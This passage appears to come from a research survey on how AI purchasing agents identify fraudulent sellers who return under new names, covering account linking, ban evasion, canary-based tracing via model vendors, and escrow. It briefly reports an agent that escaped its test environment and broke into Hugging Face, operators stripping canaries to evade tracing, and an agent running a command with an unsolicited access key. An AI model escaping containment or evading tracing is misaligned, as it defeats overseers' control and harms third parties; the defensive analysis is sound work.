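| Writing style | Little for one product description, much more over a long history | Often in short descriptions, rarely in long histories |
| Pattern of failure | A change to the product itself | Sometimes, if several sellers rely on the same faulty source |

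Xiong and colleagues explain that in ERC-8004, an agent's payout address is its owner's wallet unless the owner proves control of another one. Sellers that share a wallet therefore often have the same owner, but not always. On Ethereum, 1% of wallets own 58.5% of the registered agents, partly because platforms register agents for their users.

Shared code is weaker evidence that two names belong to the same counterparty, because different authors often publish similar code. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, compared 137,470 "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. Two thirds had at least one close copy, and 95.3% of the matching pairs came from different authors. They also found 6,376 skills related to 938 that had security-relevant code patterns, and 42% of the related skills contained the same pattern. They treat a match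 as a reason to inspect a skill, not as proof. *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (2026) also found similar code across hundreds of repositories, in groups of up to 38.

A matching product description is stronger evidence than matching code that two names belong to the same seller. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no near-identical tool descriptions from different authors, though it could examine only the 48.8% of sampled servers that started. A mismatch is weak evidence that two sellers are different, because the author with the most working servers in the sample had seven whose descriptions did not closely match one another. A cheat can also copy an honest seller's description, which would make the honest seller look like the cheat's partner.

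### Evidence from people who came back

The best data on how real users return under new names come from Wikipedia. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022) covers 8,551 cases in which a banned user opened another account and moderators banned that one too. Half of the new accounts appeared within about five days of the first ban.

The users' interests were a better sign of who they were than their names. On average, a user's banned account and new account had both edited 12% of the pages that either had edited, compared with 0.01% for a banned account paired with an unrelated troublemaker's. Their vocabularies overlapped by 11.8%, against 4.6% for unrelated pairs. About a third of the new accounts lasted longer than the old ones. Compared with the accounts that moderators caught sooner, these had usernames less like the old ones but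 returned to the same pages slightly more often.

Niverthi and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on such features, leaving out usernames because they are easy to change. After an account's first three edits, the model had an 85% chance of ranking a returning user above an ordinary newcomer. When an account was about to be banned, the model had a 90% chance of ranking a returning user above an unrelated offender. These figures may be too optimistic, since the data include only people whom moderators had already caught. Subject matter is also less distinctive in a market, where dozens of honest sellers may offer share prices, than on a site with millions of pages.

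Language models have made it easier to link accounts by what people write. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) split Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later part, at least a year apart, and tried to match them among 10,000 candidates. When set strictly enough that 99% of its matches were correct, their system matched about a third of the users. These users had written a lot and weren't hiding. In another test, on film discussions, the system was set so that 90% of its matches were correct. It found 48.1% of users who had mentioned ten or more of the same films in both sets of discussions, but only 3.1% of those with one film in common. A new seller with a single product description gives such a system very little text to match.

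A related method, in which an agent searches the web for the person behind an account, cost $1 to $4 per profile. That is too much for a buyer of one-cent tables but affordable for a marketplace that screens sellers. The same tools can expose dissidents, abuse survivors and anyone else with a good reason to keep two accounts from being linked.

Patterns of failure have a different drawback, because the buyer sees them only after a failure. If the false prices from Linden Quotes contain the same odd errors as those from Ferrow Data, the investment firm's agent can merge the two records after one bad purchase. With the firm's settings, the seller then makes only one sale under the new name instead of two.

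### How much a match proves

Suppose 5% of new names belong to returning cheats, and a linking test flags 80% of those names but also 5% of the names of honest newcomers. Out of 1,000 new names, the test would flag, on average, 40 of the 50 that belong to cheats and 47.5 of the 950 that belong to honest newcomers. So only 40 of the 87.5 flagged names, or about 46%, would belong to cheats.

In general, if *π* is the share of cheats among new names, *t* the share of cheats that the test catches and *f* the share of honest newcomers it flags, then

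share of flagged names that are cheats = *πt* ÷ (*πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

A flag from the same test is more reliable in markets where returning cheats are more common. If 1% of new names are returning cheats, they make up 14% of the flagged names. In the earlier market, where ten cheats used ten names each alongside 90 honest sellers, they make up 95%. Lermen and colleagues add a term to this formula for users whom the test links to the wrong old account. When only one account in 10,000 had a true match, 90% of the matches their method made could still be correct, but it then found only about 9% of the possible matches.

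Since 46% of the sellers the test flags are cheats, refusing them all would turn away more honest sellers than cheats. The agent should ask them for more proof instead. The firm's agent could request a free sample and compare it with the exchange's figures, ask for a stake or an owner credential, or pay only after delivery. These checks take an honest newcomer a little time, but they require a cheat to produce real prices or put money at risk. Only about 1% of the names the test doesn't flag belong to cheats, so the agent can treat those names more generously than newcomers in general.

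A second test helps if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If it is as accurate as the first, it would raise the share of cheats among names flagged by both to 93%. But errors often coincide. For example, two honest sellers who built their tools from the same template may share both code and hosting, so counting these as two separate matches would overstate the evidence.

### Tracing an agent through its model provider

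The buyer cannot get some of the records that would link two names. When an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, Hugging Face detected the attack but could not tell from the traffic whose agent it was. The companies identified the agent when their separate investigations connected. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a routine way to find out whose agent is involved. Most capable agents send what they read to a model on a vendor's servers, and the vendor logs each request under a customer account.

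Their method uses "canaries", which are distinctive signals hidden in ordinary content:

1. An authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a secret selection of canaries in something the agent will read.
2. It notes when the agent read this and sends the canaries and a short time window to the vendor.
3. The vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window and counts the canaries in each.
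4. The vendor ranks the sessions that contain enough of them. It can then warn or suspend the account holder, or pass the candidates to the authority.

A canary can be an exact string, such as an invented reference number. The vendor's search found every reference number that the researchers placed in conversations. But ordinary summarising or a hostile operator can remove a string. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use combinations of broader properties, such as a caller's mood and topic, which the agent needs to do its job. The table gives the results with five such properties.

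| Content | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% |

When the operator knew the full list of possible properties and rewrote its input to remove them, the detection rate fell to 19.2% for conversations and 71.4% for hacking exercises, but only to 93.9% for web pages. The rewriting also damaged the agent's work in the settings where researchers measured this. The detection rates for web pages and hacking exercises may be somewhat inflated, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones.

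The base-rate problem arises again here and is more severe. If 10,000 conversations are active in the time window and one is the target, a false-match rate of 1.5% produces 150 false matches. Requiring a session to contain at least six of nine properties lowers the rate to 0.2%, which still leaves 20 false matches, and the search finds 79% of targets. Chocron and colleagues therefore describe the output as a list of candidates for review, and want vendors to accept requests only from authorised parties and to log every request.

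The method covers only models that a vendor hosts, including open models on rented services. It does not cover an operator that runs a model on its own machines, or Ferrow Data if it is an ordinary program that makes up numbers without a language model. The search also ends at a customer account, which is another identifier. Two names that trace back to one account very probably have one operator, but the operator can separate them again by opening a second account, unless the vendor verifies its customers' identities.

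### Lessons about kinds of counterparty

An agent doesn't have to work out who Linden Quotes is if the lesson it learned from Ferrow Data doesn't depend on the name. Instead of "Ferrow Data, false prices, do not use", it could write "Don't buy from a price feed that promises hourly prices and can't show yesterday's correctly."

Agents have picked up habits of this sort by themselves. In *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi et al., 2026), six agents ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks. One of them accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender. The agents then began to keep a trust level for each contact and to verify outcomes instead of accepting claims. A contact can escape its trust level by changing its name, but verification applies to every contact. *OpenLife* doesn't measure whether either habit prevented later mistakes.

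A lesson can survive a rename and still describe the wrong thing. An agent that learns "New one-cent price feeds are frauds" will reject every honest newcomer with a cheap product. A more useful lesson has the agent check something an honest newcomer can provide, such as yesterday's prices. The sceptical prompt that Karten and colleagues gave their buyers is closer to this, since it specified what to check.

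Language models form unfair generalisations. Guo and Xu (2025), in *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, simulated a workplace where agents had no initial reason to favour anyone. The agents still developed stereotypes about one another, which grew stronger over more rounds and when some agents had authority over others. The experiment studied colleagues, not sellers, but a buyer that generalises from a few frauds could make the same mistake.

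Remembering more can also make an agent less cooperative. In *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), seven language models played four games in which everyone does best by cooperating but each player is tempted to defect. Copies of the same model played together for up to 500 rounds and could see between zero and 80 past rounds. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the visible history grew. In the other ten, it stayed at 95% or more. In a game about trust, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 1.4% of the time with no history, 51.2% with two rounds and 9.5% with 80.

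Cooperation declined because of what the history contained, not its length. When the researchers kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented records of cooperation, cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. Written reasoning often made the decline worse. In the game where reasoning affected Llama-3.3-70B most, the model cooperated 6.9% of the time with 80 rounds of history when it reasoned first, and always when it answered directly.

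The experiment shows that a long list of past defections can keep an agent from repairing its relationship with the party that defected. It doesn't show distrust spreading to strangers, because these players always faced the same known partners. An agent could also come to distrust an innocent newcomer if a search for "price feed" fills its prompt with old frauds by other sellers, but nobody appears to have tested this. A cautious design would store the check that exposed each fraud and keep the list of frauds out of the prompt.

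### Pooling evidence instead of verdicts

A lesson about a kind of seller is also easier to share than a rating, because it remains useful when the seller's name changes. Cairn stores raters' written reasons alongside its scores, and an agent can search these reasons by describing its task. An agent looking for hourly share prices might find complaints about Ferrow Data and learn what to check before it buys from Linden Quotes.

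At present, such a search is worst at finding warnings. Chard and colleagues tested it with 894 tasks from Cairn's records. For 65% of the tasks, the top five results included the tool or data source that the agent had actually used. When that tool or source had mostly bad ratings, the figure was only 34%, because reports of failure resemble the description of a task less than reports of success do. An agent that finds no complaints should therefore not treat this as a sign of safety.

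A pool may also contain little honest experience. When Xiong and colleagues removed the feedback of suspected Sybils from the ERC-8004 registry, 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum and 86.8% on Base had no valid ratings left. Warnings can be false too. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent sent a false accusation to its whole mailing list.

Agents can reduce this problem by sharing evidence that others can check. If the firm's agent publishes the false price table next to the exchange's figures, any other agent can repeat the comparison without trusting the firm. The seller's signature on the table would prove that the firm didn't invent it. In OpenLife, one agent exposed a fraudulent marketplace for odd jobs and the others received the warning, so they didn't each have to discover the fraud. This worked among six agents that already knew one another, but agents in an open pool would need the evidence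 as well as the warning.

### Checking the delivery before paying

A buyer that inspects each delivery before it pays doesn't need to know the seller's identity. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the buyer locks the fee in escrow, where neither side can spend it yet. The seller delivers the work with evidence that it is complete. An evaluator checks the submission, then releases the fee to the seller or returns it to the buyer. If the check always detects false prices, Ferrow Data earns nothing from them under any name, so it has no reason to change its name.

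*TessPay* (2026) notes that buyers usually pay for an agent's service before the agent carries out the task. In x402, the payment settles within the same web exchange that delivers the data, so the buyer has no time to inspect the data before paying.

A check is worth its cost if

share of bad deliveries × share of those the check catches × loss avoided > cost of the check

If one table in ten is false and the firm risks only the one-cent price, even a perfect check is worth at most a tenth of a cent. If a false table would lead to a $50 mistake in a valuation, the check is worth up to $5.

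Checking takes the least work when a small sample is enough. If a fraction *b* of the entries in a table are false, a random sample of *s* entries contains at least one false entry with a probability of about 1 − (1 − *b*)*ˢ*. If the whole table is made up, checking one entry is enough to find out. If a fifth of the entries are false, a sample of ten includes a false one 89% of the time, but if only 1% are false, it includes one less than 10% of the time. Programs with good tests also take little work to check, as do proofs that a computer can verify, because the buyer doesn't have to redo the work.

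Escrow has weaknesses too. A buyer can copy the data, claim that it was false and take back the fee. An independent evaluator can settle such disputes, but the evaluator is another counterparty, with its own name and record. An honest seller may also deliver exactly what an agent ordered and still leave the agent's user worse off, for example with nonrefundable flights in the wrong week (*RAILS*, 2026).

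A tool that passes a trial still needs later checks. *Trust No Tool* tests agents on 1,970 cases in which tools behave well in trial calls and cause harm only when the final call meets hidden conditions. The best defence examined both the tool's history and the exact call the agent was about to make. It let through 4.2% of the harmful calls and blocked 5% of the harmless ones. If 5% of all calls were harmful, about half of the calls it blocked would be harmless. Its overall score fell from 84.2 to 56.9 out of 100 on cases unlike those in its training.

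Buyers can't check some purchases in time, however much they spend on checking. A buyer of a forecast has to wait for the outcome. A firm that sends confidential accounts to an outside tool can't see whether the tool keeps a copy, and a customer in Erlei and Meub's repair market can't tell whether an expensive repair was necessary. These buyers still need a seller with something to lose, such as a stake or a long record, or with an owner whom a court can reach.
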